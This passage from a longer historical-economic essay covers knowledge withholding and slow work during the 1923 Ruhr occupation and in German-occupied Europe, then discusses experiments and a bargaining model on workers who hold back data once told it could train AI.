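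The resistance in the Ruhr was open refusal on a government's instructions, unlike the quiet resistance in Scott's Malay village. But people also took away knowledge that the occupiers needed. The syndicate that marketed the district's coal moved its headquarters, archives and operating plans to Hamburg, out of French reach. MICUM's engineers could count the coal at a pithead, but without those files they would have had to work out which mine supplied which grade to which customer.

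Miners kept producing coal at first. In March, output was still 73 percent of the 1922 average, although hardly any of the coal reached France. In these early months, the occupiers were shorter of transport than of coal.

### Running the trains without the railwaymen

The Ruhr's railways had grown up around its collieries and steelworks, and running them took local knowledge as well as general railway experience. A signalman worked rows of levers connected to distant signals and points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. Locking gear blocked many dangerous combinations of levers, but he still had to know which levers set the route to each siding. In the yards, men sorted wagons by destination and had to judge how fast each would roll and how many a track could hold. Timetable staff needed to know where a slow coal train could wait while a faster one passed.

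Many German railwaymen walked off the job when the French tried to ship out stocks of coal. In some places they removed the signs from stations and signal boxes, so a French signalman could face unlabelled levers in a station he couldn't identify.

At Easter 1923, railwaymen also drove eight loaded goods trains out of the occupied area near Wesel, while 305 heavily armed members of nationalist paramilitary groups guarded the route. The historian Gerd Krüger notes in *Ein Fanal des Widerstandes im Ruhrgebiet* that escapes by single locomotives or whole trains were not unusual.

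France sent far too few replacements. At the end of January, a British newspaper's correspondent counted 3,500 French railwaymen, or five per station, for a network that needed 70,000 skilled men, according to the Evening Post's *French Staff Too Small* (1923). He also reported that many trains, including military ones, had been derailed. Inexperience probably caused some of these accidents and sabotage others. Krüger writes that within two days of the invasion, an engineer at the Krupp steelworks was recruiting a former paramilitary leader to blow up the main lines to the west. A railway official had already assembled twenty men with suitable experience just outside the occupied area. The number of derailments is therefore a poor measure of how well the French were learning the work.

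Degoutte had few railwaymen, so he used them where they mattered most to him. According to the Evening Post's *Left Bank of Rhine* (1923), he put them in selected stations on the routes to France and Belgium and hoped that junior German staff would cooperate at the others. The FAA made a similar choice in 1981 when it closed its quieter control towers.

Degoutte may also have wasted a chance to get experienced men back. A Paris newspaper, quoted in *Railwaymen Back Down*, reported that within weeks of the invasion, strikers at Recklinghausen wanted to return to work. They had earlier sent Degoutte an ultimatum to withdraw his troops from railway property, and he refused to see them until they apologised for its tone. The newspaper favoured the occupation and may have exaggerated how eager the men were.

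### The occupiers' own railway

In early March the occupiers put the railways of the whole occupied territory under a Franco-Belgian administration, usually called the Régie. According to Hansard (1923), the record of British parliamentary debates, they created it by Ordinance No. 149 of the Rhineland High Commission, the Allied body that governed the occupied left bank of the Rhine. Important lines ran through Britain's occupation zone around Cologne, and members of Parliament wanted to know who would control them. Hansard records that when one member asked on 12 March what staff the Régie would employ and who would decide its traffic, the minister could not tell him.

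The Régie was still moving very little coal in April. The Daily Chronicle's correspondent in Düsseldorf, summing up the first hundred days in *Ruhr Conditions*, wrote that a coal train now left for France every 6 hours, compared with one every 28½ minutes before. That was a drop from about 50 trains a day to 4.

By August the French press was describing a different railway. Le Matin claimed that the exploitation of the occupied districts was becoming better organised every day and that receipts covered 97 percent of expenses, as the Waikato Times' *French Rule in Ruhr* (1923) relayed. The cable does not make clear whether that percentage refers only to the railways, and Le Matin had no wish to embarrass the French government. Still, the Régie clearly improved between spring and late summer. It did so with hardly any of the original workforce, since Le Matin also reported that only 7,000 German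 railwaymen remained in the territory, compared with 70,000 in March. (The Stratford Evening Post's *French Occupation* (1923) printed the March figure in the same cable as 76,000.)

The occupiers had expelled many of the missing men. Expulsion punished resisters and frightened others, but it also removed the people who could have taught the newcomers how the stations worked. The French had to learn mostly by trial and error, on a railway that Germans were still trying to disrupt. German leaflets urged the public not to travel on the Régie's trains. A file in the Landesarchiv Nordrhein-Westfalen, *Geiselfahrten auf der Regiebahn (Einzelfälle, Berichte) Beiakten*, covers cases between September 1923 and June 1924 in which the occupiers made hostages ride on trains, presumably to deter bombers.

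The Germans had faced much the same task in 1914, when they took over railways in occupied Belgium and northern France. The lines belonged to several companies with different signalling systems, and every station had its own arrangements. German staff studied all this in detail and had printed instructions for their colleagues by May 1915, according to *Exploitation des chemins de fer des régions occupées*. They also simplified the timetable. On main lines they ran one train every 15 minutes, all at the same speed, a system railwaymen call parallel paths. No train had to overtake another, so staff did not need to know the best places for overtaking. An occupier with enough staff and time could evidently replace much of the local knowledge in less than a year, provided it accepted a cruder service.

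### Coal, coke and the occupiers' accounts

Ruhr production kept falling long after the trains started running again. Lorraine's furnaces needed coke, which is coal with the gases driven off, and coke output fell further than coal output. The figures below come from a German coal industry report that Greer reprints.

| Month | Coal (million tons) | Coke (million tons) | Coal compared with 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|
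| Monthly average, 1922 | 8.05 | 2.08 | 100% |
| January 1923 | 7.72 | 2.13 | 96% |
| March 1923 | 5.87 | 1.62 | 73% |
| May 1923 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 33% |
| August 1923 | 1.56 | 0.28 | 19% |
| September 1923 | 1.73 | 0.27 | 21% |
| November 1923 | 1.96 | 0.36 | 24% |
| December 1923 | 4.29 | 0.63 | 53% |
| February 1924 | 7.58 | 1.44 | 94% |

The occupiers caused part of the decline themselves by sealing the Ruhr off from the rest of Germany and stopping coal shipments there. Mines could no longer deliver to their main customers, and the French could seize any coal stockpiled at the pithead. Greer thought the occupiers achieved little beyond seizing these stocks while the resistance lasted. They never seriously tried to work the mines with soldiers or forced labour, because the industry was too large and they had hardly anyone to direct it.

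In 1922 the Allies received about 18 million tons of German coal, or roughly 1.5 million tons a month, counting coke as the coal needed to make it. Estimates of how far deliveries fell vary. The historian Mario Kessler writes, in an extract on Perlego, that by the end of March the occupiers were getting 1 percent of the coal they had received before. The Daily Chronicle's correspondent estimated that France and Belgium had obtained 300,000 tons in a hundred days, nearly 6 percent of the 5.25 million they could have expected without an invasion.

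In 1923, the Allies received 7.6 million tons of coal, or 42 percent of the 1922 total. If the newspaper's figure for the first hundred days is about right, they must have received more than half the 1922 rate during the rest of the year. The comparison is rough, because the annual total includes Italy and Luxembourg and the newspaper's figure does not. Still, it suggests that the spring figures often quoted in accounts of the occupation understate how much the occupiers eventually received.

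The Ruhr lost roughly five tons of coal output for every ton it kept from the Allies. It produced about 54 million tons less in 1923 than in 1922, while the Allies received about 10 million tons less.

The occupiers' costs are harder to establish. In May, Poincaré put the cost of the occupation up to 1 May at 63.65 million francs. He offset this with 36 million francs from customs duties, export licences, forests and fines, and 36.68 million in seized coal and coke, leaving a surplus of about 9 million francs, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Ruhr Occupation* (1923). But *Ruhr Conditions* had reported in April that France admitted spending £15 million, about a billion francs at the exchange rate of the time. Poincaré may have left out what the army would have cost at home. Neither figure seems to include what French industry lost by going without German coke. Lorraine's iron mines also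 suffered because German steelworks stopped buying their ore.

### How the resistance ended

People in the Ruhr could refuse to work for months because the German government paid them. It gave firms cheap loans and direct compensation in return for keeping their employees on and having them maintain the equipment. It also kept paying public employees who had stopped working. Eventually it covered between 60 and 100 percent of all wages in the district.

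The German government could not raise the money to pay the resisters through taxes, because the occupation had cut it off from the revenue of its richest industrial region. It paid them mainly by printing money. The rest of Germany also had to buy British coal, which used up foreign currency. The mark had been losing value for years, but in 1923 it collapsed. A US dollar cost about 17,000 marks in January and 4.2 trillion in November. As prices rose, the government had to print more money to pay the same wages, which pushed prices up again. The occupiers also confiscated cash, and had seized 16 billion marks by mid-April, according to *Ruhr Conditions*.

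The occupiers made refusal more dangerous. They arrested the steel magnates Fritz Thyssen and Gustav Krupp, and imposed between 120,000 and 150,000 penalties, mostly deportations. They had expelled about 40,000 people by mid-April. Families of expelled officials had four days to follow them, according to Century Ireland's *Tensions rise in the Ruhr as Germans opt for passive resistance*. About 137 people died in shootings and other incidents during the occupation. Food deliveries became so unreliable that charities and officials sent up to 300,000 hungry children to farms elsewhere in Germany. By summer there were food riots in the Ruhr and signs that some people were ready to work with the French.

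A wave of strikes brought down the German government in August, and the new chancellor, Gustav Stresemann, called off passive resistance on 26 September. The president's proclamation spoke of more than 180,000 men, women and children driven from their homes. The *Amtsblatt der Reichsbahndirektion, Karlsruhe* (1923), a railway gazette, reprinted the proclamation for all staff. In *Time* magazine's view, Germany only appeared to admit defeat, and Stresemann had made a gesture to satisfy French honour. But he had little choice, because he could not stabilise the currency while paying an entire industrial region not to work.

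The resistance had officially ended, but coal deliveries did not resume at once. France would not negotiate with Berlin about them, so MICUM dealt directly with the mine owners. A few firms signed in October, and the main coal owners followed on 23 November. Under these agreements, the mines delivered part of their output for free and paid overdue coal tax and a levy on the coal they sold. The German government later reimbursed them, as it had promised. Miners had to accept longer shifts.

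Output more than doubled between November and December. The mines' own staff were back at work, and they did not have to relearn anything. Coke deliveries to France and Luxembourg soon returned almost to their old level, reaching 5.4 million tons in 1924, compared with 5.8 million in 1922. Greer reports that coal deliveries recovered much less.

### Whether the occupation paid

Greer judged the occupation "worse than useless" as a way of getting more coal and coke, since the Allies received less in both 1923 and 1924 than in 1922, before it began. The historian Conan Fischer, in *The Ruhr crisis 1923-1924*, calls it a failed attempt to extract reparations by force. In his entry for 1914-1918-online, he concludes that France gained little material benefit. When its finances deteriorated, France had to seek help from Britain and the United States, which wanted it out of the Ruhr. Under the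 Dawes Plan of 1924, Germany resumed payments on easier terms and France agreed to leave. The Régie handed the railways back that November, and the last troops left in August 1925.

The political scientist Peter Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, draws a different lesson from this and four other occupations, arguing that a ruthless invader can exploit a conquered industrial society by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. Many writers had assumed that modern nationalism makes such societies too costly to hold. Harrison, reviewing the book in *Peter Liberman, Does Conquest Pay?*, explains that Liberman thinks economic development gives an occupier more ways to apply pressure and the population more reason to cooperate. The Ruhr illustrates this well, because a miner in Essen depended on wages and on food that came by train, whereas a peasant can often feed himself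 while he hides grain from the state.

Liberman concedes that massive popular opposition will defeat invaders whom moral, international or economic constraints prevent from using enough coercion, according to Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you*. Harrison adds that conquest also failed to pay when the occupier had too little time or cared more about geopolitics than profit. France was harsh in 1923, but it faced most of these constraints. It needed American and British credit, had promised not to stay, and had a prime minister who wanted to weaken Germany as well as collect from it. Liberman can therefore accept that France did badly in the spring of 1923 without giving up his argument. This makes the argument hard to test, because one can explain almost any unprofitable occupation by saying that the occupier was not ruthless enough.

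Some of the disagreement is about which months to count. Sharp's theory that rulers depend on cooperation fits the spring of 1923 very well, when tens of thousands of people refused to run the railways and the occupiers got almost nothing. By the winter, the same population was producing coal under agreements that favoured France. The historian Sally Marks counted the receipts from the whole operation and concluded that the occupying powers made a net profit of nearly 900 million gold marks. For comparison, the Allies' reduced demand on Germany for 1922 alone was 2.2 billion in cash and goods.

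Also, nobody knows what France would have received if it had stayed out of the Ruhr. Greer compares the occupation with 1922, when Germany was still delivering large amounts of coal. But Germany had already stopped paying cash and was asking for a longer reprieve, so deliveries might have shrunk anyway.

The resisters were unusual in having a government beyond the occupiers' reach that could pay them, and both sides have to allow for this. The payments let them hold out for eight months, far longer than most of them could have managed without wages. But however well the railwaymen kept their knowledge from the French, the resistance could last only as long as that government could afford it. When Germany occupied most of western Europe in 1940, it was far less restrained than France had been, and it could draw on the revenues of the countries it controlled.

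## Slow work and sabotage in German-occupied Europe

Germany made the countries it conquered in 1940 pay for their own occupation. France at first paid 400 million francs a day, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, and the Germans could spend the money on whatever French factories produced. Unlike the Ruhr's railwaymen in 1923, most workers, engineers and technicians in occupied Europe had no friendly government paying them to stay at home, and they risked death if they openly refused to work. In September 1941, after workers in Oslo went on strike over a lost milk ration, the Germans executed two trade unionists.

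Many people therefore stayed at work and did less than they could. This probably reduced the output Germany received, but historians cannot say by how much, because hunger, shortages and poor tools reduced it too.

### Slow work in the Czech lands and Poland

Germany occupied the Czech lands in March 1939, and their factories, including the large Škoda works in Plzeň, made weapons for the German army. Czech workers went on strike that year, mainly because of inflation. Kokoska (2018) recounts that the authorities banned strikes in June 1939 and that the strikes faded after the government adjusted wages. From early 1940 the authorities treated any strike as attempted sabotage. Military courts, and later special tribunals, tried the cases. Another wave of strikes in the summer of 1941 was one reason Hitler put Reinhard Heydrich, a senior SS leader, in charge in Prague.

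News reports from outside occupied Europe said that a campaign of slow work was doing enormous damage. In October 1941, British Official Wireless' *The Prague Arrests* claimed that it had often cut production by 40 to 60 percent. That December, the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Nazi Wiles* cited confidential reports that war production had fallen further since Heydrich began executing people. A few months later, *Every Fifth Machine Guarded* repeated a claim by the Czechoslovak Press Bureau in London that the Germans had posted a guard at every fifth machine in the Škoda works.

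All three reports came from a side that wanted the world to believe the Czechs were resisting. They gave no figures for hours worked or materials delivered, and nobody seems to have found productivity data confirming a fall of 40 to 60 percent. Even if the story about the guards is true, it would mainly show that the Germans were suspicious. A guard can stop someone from damaging a machine, but he would have trouble spotting slow work unless he knew the job.

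Heydrich had several hundred people executed within about two months, but he also gave arms factory workers extra rations. Ludlová (2016), in *Scientific Management of Labour and Production in the Protectorate*, argues that the Germans also drew on a Czech research institute that specialised in scientific management, the field that grew out of Taylor's time studies. Its experts could have helped the Germans set a pace for each job.

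In Poland, the underground painted tortoises on walls as a call to work slowly for the Germans. Output per worker is an even poorer guide to resistance there, because nobody could live on the official rations. Many workers regularly missed work to trade on the black market or look for food, which lowered output whether or not they wanted to resist.

American planners also hoped that slow work would hurt Germany. In January 1944 the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, issued a *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* on encouraging ordinary people in occupied countries to obstruct the occupier without special tools or training. Its methods included slow and clumsy work, and the planners assumed that many small acts would add up. They thought being stupid on purpose went against human nature, so most people would need encouragement and some assurance that others were doing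 the same. The manual is good evidence of what the planners expected, but it did not measure what slow work had achieved by then.

### Heavy water at Vemork

A specialist might seem to have more power than an ordinary factory worker because fewer people can do his job. Jomar Brun was one of the few people who knew how to produce heavy water on an industrial scale. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and German physicists wanted it for experimental nuclear reactors. Brun worked for Norsk Hydro, whose plant at Vemork in Norway was the first to make heavy water in large amounts. According to the Nuclear Museum, he had designed the production process with Leif Tronstad, a chemistry professor.

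The Germans took control of Vemork in 1940 and repeatedly demanded more heavy water. When the company's senior managers protested, the Germans arrested the managing director, Bjarne Eriksen, and sent him to a concentration camp, as Hydro's *The heroes of Telemark* recounts. Brun, who managed the heavy-water unit, did not refuse openly, but histories of the operation often report that he secretly contaminated the process from time to time, which interrupted production. Few people could have distinguished deliberate interference from an ordinary fault in such a new process. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how much output was lost.

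Brun probably did the Germans more harm by telling the Allies what he knew. He was the main source of the photographs and sketches of the plant that reached London, and in late 1942 he escaped to Britain. Tronstad, who had designed the process with him, was already there. In *The Vemork Action*, an account for the CIA, one of the saboteurs credits Tronstad with planning and organising the industrial sabotage.

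A British attempt to attack the Vemork plant failed in November 1942, according to Archaeology's *The Secrets of Sabotage*. On the night of 27 February 1943, Norwegian commandos got into the basement and blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water. They also destroyed about 500 kilograms of heavy water, but the Germans restarted production within a few months. American bombers attacked in November 1943. They killed about twenty Norwegian civilians and did little damage to the heavy-water equipment, but the Germans gave up production at Vemork and decided to move the remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry that was carrying it.

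The plant had kept working after Brun left, and the Germans repaired it without him, so he was replaceable. Norsk Hydro still had other staff who knew the process. The loss of the heavy water may not have mattered much to the war. The Nuclear Museum attributes the failure of the German bomb programme mainly to poor coordination and a lack of support among scientists, the government and the military.

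### The Dutch railway strike

For four years, Dutch railwaymen kept trains running under German occupation, including those that deported Dutch Jews. On 17 September 1944, the Dutch government in London called on them to strike in support of Operation Market Garden, an Allied attempt to capture bridges over the country's main rivers. More than 30,000 stopped work. According to the Spoorwegmuseum's *The railway strike*, the government hoped to keep German soldiers and equipment from reaching the fighting in time, and expected liberation within weeks or even days. But the operation failed, the north and west of the country remained occupied, and the strike lasted almost eight months.

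The Germans soon got trains running themselves, and the museum calls the military effect minimal. Their task was much easier than the one the French had faced in the Ruhr, because they mainly needed to move their own troops and supplies, not restore the services Dutch civilians depended on, and they could bring experienced railwaymen from across the border.

The Germans punished the strikers by blocking food transports to the densely populated provinces of North and South Holland for six weeks, while using their own trains to supply themselves, according to Anne Frank House's *Hunger winter*. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the Dutch Hunger Winter* calls the punishment an embargo on all inland shipping that made it almost impossible to bring food from the farms. Coal could no longer come from Limburg in the south because it lay beyond the front line. About 20,000 people died in the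 famine that winter.

The strike was only one cause of the famine. De Zwarte (2020), in *Prevenir los disturbios y las enfermedades*, re-examines the widespread view that a deliberate German policy of starvation was to blame. The German authorities had reasons to keep people fed, since mass hunger could lead to riots and disease. An underground fund replaced the strikers' wages, and many strikers went into hiding. This let them keep their skills from the Germans until the end of the war, but by then Dutch civilians needed those skills far more than the German army did.

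### French aircraft for the Luftwaffe

The French aircraft industry offers better evidence of how slow work affected output, because its factories had quotas and historians have counted what they delivered. *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry* (Chapman, 1990) explains that the factories stood idle after the defeat of 1940 and laid off most of their quarter of a million employees. Employers and the collaborating Vichy government wanted German orders because these would save jobs and keep the factories intact.

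Hans Hemmen, the chief German negotiator, expected slowdowns and sabotage, so he demanded shares in the state-owned firms as security until they delivered what Germany had ordered. The French managed to refuse, partly because the industry relied on a complex network of subcontractors that only they knew how to manage. The Germans settled for the right to oversee production and some influence over who sat on the firms' boards.

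Under a July 1941 agreement, French factories were to build 2,275 aircraft for Germany and 1,101 for France over two years. By early 1943 they had met only 53 percent of Germany's aircraft quota and 47 percent of its engine quota. Chapman attributes the shortfall partly to deliberate delays on the shop floor, along with problems in starting production, design changes, shortages of machinery and electricity, and German efforts to move French workers to Germany.

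But France also received only 59 percent of its own quota, so most of the shortfall in German deliveries cannot have come from workers who slowed down only when building planes for Germany. If it had, the gap between the two figures should have been larger. This does not rule out slow work, because a worker making a part might not have known which country would get it, and some people may have disliked working for Vichy as well.

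Deliveries to Germany more than doubled in 1943, as Chapman's figures show.

| Period | Aircraft for Germany | Approximate monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| July 1940 to December 1942 | 1,568 | 52 |
| 1943 | 1,444 | 120 |
| January to July 1944 | 576 | 82 |

French aircraft workers arguably had more reason to resist in 1943 than before, because the Germans had occupied the whole country, claimed every aircraft for themselves and were conscripting workers for factories in Germany. Germany still received more planes, partly because it took those previously meant for France and partly because the workforce grew from about 40,000 in 1941 to 80,000 in 1942 and 100,000 by the liberation. Output might have risen faster if everyone had worked as hard as they could, but any slowdown did not prevent the increase. The fall in 1944 is hard to attribute to workers, because Allied bombing severely damaged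 ten of the fourteen major plants.

Even the number of aircraft produced is uncertain. Chapman counts 3,606 airframes and 11,254 engines over the whole occupation, whereas *Working for the enemy* counts 4,142 aircraft and 12,456 engines. The second count is about 15 percent higher for aircraft and 11 percent higher for engines, so a modest slowdown could have reduced output by less than the gap between the two counts.

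Comparing productivity in French and German aircraft factories might help, but nobody seems to have published a comparison that allows for the different aircraft they built. French factories mostly produced light transport and liaison planes based on prewar technology, while German factories concentrated on fighters and bombers. A French factory could therefore have built more planes per worker without being more productive. German workers also became more productive during the war as they gained experience with the same models. French factories had lost 4,800 machine tools to German looting by late 1940, and conscription later took some of their most experienced workers.

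### Hunger, surplus staff and deliberate slowness

French workers had several reasons to work slowly, and a patriotic worker might also have been too hungry to work faster. In March 1943 the underground Trotskyist newspaper La Vérité published *Working Women Organize the Fight to Slow Down Production* (1943), in which a worker complained about food, wages, labour conscription and prolonging the war. She said that a manual worker who ate in a restaurant was hungry again an hour later, and concluded that "everything pushes workers to work as little as possible".

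In June 1942, a study of workers at one aircraft company in the Paris region found that they had lost at least 33 pounds on average. By 1943, many were working fifty hours a week or more. They would probably have produced less per hour than before the war even if they had wholeheartedly supported Germany.

To protect people from conscription, managers hired more workers than they needed, which made output per worker look worse. German officials seem to have suspected this. In a discussion preserved in the records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, one of them asked Erhard Milch, the head of aircraft production, whether someone might object that French plants had more skilled workers than they could justify. This surplus hiring deprived Germany of labour without requiring other workers to slow down.

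An invented example shows how difficult it is to separate these causes. Suppose output per worker in a factory has fallen to 60 percent of its pre-war level. A historian estimates that hunger reduced what people could do by 15 percent, that power cuts and missing parts wasted 10 percent of their working time, and that 10 percent of the staff were surplus. Together these would have reduced output to about 69 percent (0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9), so people must also have deliberately worked about 13 percent more slowly than they could. But if hunger reduced their capacity by 25 percent, output would have fallen to about 61 percent without any deliberate slowness, and people would have slowed their work by only about 1 percent. No French factory's records seem precise enough to show which estimate is right.

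There is good evidence that some people deliberately worked slowly. Chapman describes a factory director in Bordeaux who agreed with the Resistance to limit production and tell it about shipments of finished parts. In return, the Resistance left his machinery alone. In a few other plants, workers and managers together kept the pace of work remarkably slow. Engineers also withheld their design skills. In Cannes, one company's design staff avoided German contracts, continued their own projects in secret and flew a new prototype to the Free French in North Africa.

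These cases were probably not typical. Chapman found that most employers ran their plants at 50 to 100 percent of capacity. According to the City of Paris, the sectors that Germany considered strategic operated at full capacity, with working weeks that sometimes exceeded sixty hours. The two accounts may be compatible, since a factory can run sixty hours a week with every machine staffed while its workers go more slowly than they could.

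Deliberate damage is easier to measure than slow work but harder to get away with, because inspectors checked aircraft parts thoroughly and supervisors watched the workers. Official surveys put the damage from patriotic sabotage in the aircraft industry at more than 193 million francs. That was almost five times the damage the Germans did as they retreated, but tiny compared with the damage from Allied bombs.

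### How the occupiers kept production going

After November 1942 the Germans put their own administrators alongside French factory directors throughout the aircraft industry. These administrators could inspect the work and track orders through the plant, but they still relied on French managers and supervisors, some of whom were helping to slow the work.

Open refusal was much easier to punish. In May 1943, workers at a plant in Sartrouville, near Paris, stopped work one afternoon over pay cuts for lateness and absence. The managers called the local German authorities, who arrested the suspected leaders at home. At the engine maker Gnôme-et-Rhône, 6,400 workers and technicians struck for a day, and managers there also invited the Germans to make arrests. Workers responded by keeping their protests short. One activist counted 84 brief stoppages at one plant outside Paris between October 1942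 and July 1944.

The Germans also took hostages. In August 1942, after a failed attack on a German train in Rotterdam, they shot five prominent Dutchmen who had nothing to do with it. Such reprisals could deter sabotage, since an explosion was a definite act that they could punish. They were much less useful against slow work, because a factory that produced too little every day gave the Germans no particular incident to respond to.

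Employers could also offer rewards. In September 1943 a skilled aircraft worker in France earned 16 francs an hour on average, compared with 14.20 in the car industry. Aircraft firms paid more to keep their workers, and their German customers covered the cost. Strategic factories in Paris had priority for scarce raw materials, and the Germans did not requisition their workers for labour elsewhere. Many workers probably valued this protection more than the extra pay.

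The alternative was deportation to a factory in Germany. Between October 1942 and March 1943, Fritz Sauckel, the head of German labour recruitment, conscripted more than 400,000 French workers. In Bordeaux alone, the Germans sent away more than a thousand skilled aircraft workers over two years. They also took machinery. Workers at an engine plant in Tarbes received three months' pay just before Christmas 1942 and had to go home. When the company recalled them in March, they found every shop except the foundry stripped of its machine tools, and had to repair German aircraft instead.

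Working too slowly could harm the workers themselves. Chapman suggests that slowdowns and sabotage made the Germans more inclined to plunder French plants instead of using them. A French factory that delivered too little might therefore lose its machines as well as its staff, while Roy's fellow machinists risked only dismissal if they produced too little.

Deportation also damaged production for Germany, because Sauckel was taking skilled workers from the same factories that the armaments minister, Albert Speer, wanted to use. In May 1943 the head of the Luftwaffe, Hermann Göring, demanded 1,500 engineers, draftsmen and technicians from French design offices. Vichy negotiated for them to go to German companies on temporary assignment while remaining employees of their French firms. This left the French firms with fewer people to develop or improve aircraft.

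### How much output slow work can explain

Germany obtained a great deal from occupied Europe despite the slow work. According to Scherner and White in *Paying for Hitler's War*, France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany. By 1943, half of the French workforce was working for the German war effort. Foreign countries covered about a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* estimates that France's payments alone required a 16 percent cut in consumption for twenty years. These figures fit Liberman's argument that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies.

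Denmark delivered only about a tenth of its industrial output to Germany, while France and the Netherlands delivered larger shares. Scherner and White attribute such differences between advanced economies to political factors, so these shares do not prove that Danish workers resisted more than French ones or that people in France and the Netherlands worked willingly. Germany could take half of a country's output even if slow work had made the total smaller.

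The surviving testimony is also unreliable. People who worked slowly hid it during the war, and afterwards many people had a reason to claim they had worked slowly, whether or not they had. Scherner and White note that economic collaboration became a taboo subject in many liberated countries, and that in Denmark people hushed up the good profits some companies had made. A manager who had run his factory at 60 percent of capacity for lack of aluminium could later say he had been resisting.

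Historians can show that particular people at particular plants worked slowly on purpose, and that this must have reduced German output, but not what share of the lost output it explains across a country or even an industry. To measure that, they would need to compare two similar factories with the same food, materials and machines, where only one had workers who wanted to hold back.

The closest thing to such a comparison comes from French aircraft factories in the summer of 1944. Chapman writes that some plants were still working remarkably well in May, despite bombing and sabotage. After the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June, managers quickly lost their authority, and many more workers stayed away, often with false sick notes. By the end of July, stoppages had virtually shut down several major plants around Paris. Power cuts and disrupted transport contributed, but the workers had not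 become hungrier or less skilled. They could now expect the Germans to leave before punishing everyone, which suggests that fear had previously kept workers from withholding far more.

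## Experiments with workers who learn that their work can train AI

Researchers who study office workers today can make a comparison that historians of occupied Europe can't. They tell some workers that an AI will learn from their work, tell similar workers something else, and count how many in each group refuse to share. In two recent experiments, workers shared less when they knew about the AI, but more than half still shared.

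### Refusing ten dollars

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) begin by noting that employers now record much of what their employees do. A company can train a chat assistant on recordings of its best call-centre agents to handle difficult customers much as they would. Other software records an employee's screen while she files an expense report, then learns to file the next one. The three economists, from Harvard and MIT, think such records can capture some tacit knowledge, because an AI can learn from what people do without anyone explaining it.

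The researchers ran their experiment on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The March 2026 version of their working paper covers 971 participants, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI systems on records of workers' behaviour, including the participants' own survey answers. The others watched a similar video that did not mention this. The researchers then offered everyone $10 to share survey data they had already provided. Of those who had learned about AI training, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the control group. The informed participants were also less willing to do future surveys at their existing wage.

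With roughly 485 people in each group, chance would very rarely produce a gap of 16 percentage points. Participants also gave up real money to protect their own paid work, since companies are beginning to use AI to simulate survey answers. But 59 percent of the informed group took the $10, and a quarter of the control group turned it down without having heard about AI training, perhaps to protect their privacy.

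The September 2025 draft reports weaker results from 1,039 full-time American workers recruited early that year. More than 80 percent said their employer had not written down some of what they knew about areas such as dealing with clients or managing projects. The workers then watched one of the two kinds of video and said how willing they would be to share what they knew with their main employer.

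The researchers asked workers about five ways of sharing knowledge, such as documenting their work in detail or giving a recorded demonstration. On an index that combined all five, informed workers were 35 percent more likely to be unwilling to share, but only one of the five differences was statistically significant on its own. Informed workers were also somewhat more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems if their employer watched them, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

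The information had little effect on participants' decisions about survey work. When the researchers asked to use that day's answers to develop an AI, the great majority in both groups agreed, though the informed group was about 3 percent less willing. Informed participants asked for $13 more on average than the other group to take a further 100-minute survey designed to help an AI imitate them. The difference shrank to $4 when the researchers pointed out that they might use somebody else's data if the price was too high. Neither difference was statistically significant.

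The gap in refusals was therefore much larger in the March version. But the earlier question did not mention a payment, and other details may have changed too, so this does not show that workers became more protective within a few months.

### Why it can pay to hold back

The September draft also sets out a model of why workers might hold back. It has one firm, several workers and two periods, such as this year and next. At the start of each period, the firm and each worker agree on a wage, and neither can commit in the first period to terms for the second.

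During the first year, each worker decides how much of her knowledge to use where the firm can record it. Her wage cannot depend on how much she reveals, because the firm does not know what she knows, so it cannot write such terms into a contract. She can hide some of her knowledge by keeping poor notes or using private channels, but hiding it takes effort and reduces the firm's output that year.

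The firm then trains an AI on the records, so when it bargains with her again, the AI could do part of her job if she left. Suppose she can produce θ, the AI can produce α without her, and she receives a share γ of whatever the firm gains by employing her. Her second-year wage is then γ × (θ − α), or nothing if the AI can produce at least as much as she can.

An invented example shows how this affects a worker's choice. She can produce 100 a year, and she and the firm split the gain equally, so she earns 50 a year without an AI. The AI will be able to produce 40 percent of whatever she reveals in the first year.

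| What she reveals in the first year | What the AI can produce | Her second-year wage | Cost to her of hiding | Wage minus that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

If she does not know about the AI, she reveals everything, and her wage falls from 50 to 30. If she does know, she does best to hide half. Her first-year wage is already set when she makes this choice, so the only downside of hiding is the effort it takes. Like Soviet managers facing the ratchet effect, she holds back because performing well now would weaken her position later.

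The firm loses too. In the second year it employs her and produces 100 with or without the AI, which is worse at the job than she is and only serves to lower her wage. But in the first year the firm produces 50 instead of 100. Both sides foresee this when they settle the first-year wage. After subtracting the effort she puts into hiding what she knows, they have 146 to divide over the two years instead of 200. Under the model's bargaining rule, each gets 73 instead of 100. If hiding took no effort, she would reveal nothing in the first year, and each side would end up with 50.

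The firm would therefore gain by promising not to train an AI on the worker's records, if she believed the promise. She might doubt it, as machinists doubted promises about piece rates.

A worker with colleagues has less reason to hide what she knows. Suppose three people do the same job and the AI can produce 40 percent of what the best of them reveals. If one of them reveals everything, the AI reaches 40 percent of full output whatever the other two do, so any effort they spend on hiding gains them nothing. Cullen and colleagues show more generally that a worker gains less from hiding when her colleagues reveal more, provided their knowledge overlaps. Roy's fellow machinists enforced their quota for a similar reason. The 41 percent who refused the $10 may also have protected very little, because if the other 59 percent gave similar answers, a company could train its imitation survey-taker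 on those.

### Selling data alone or together

One remedy would be to let each worker own the records of her work and sell them if she wished. The researchers described this policy and two others to the participants who had watched the video about AI training. Individual ownership was the most popular, with support of about 70 percent according to the text of the September draft but 64 percent according to a chart in it. In the chart, collective ownership and restrictions on using work data in AI each had about 46 percent support. Most participants would not have taken a pay cut to get a policy they liked.

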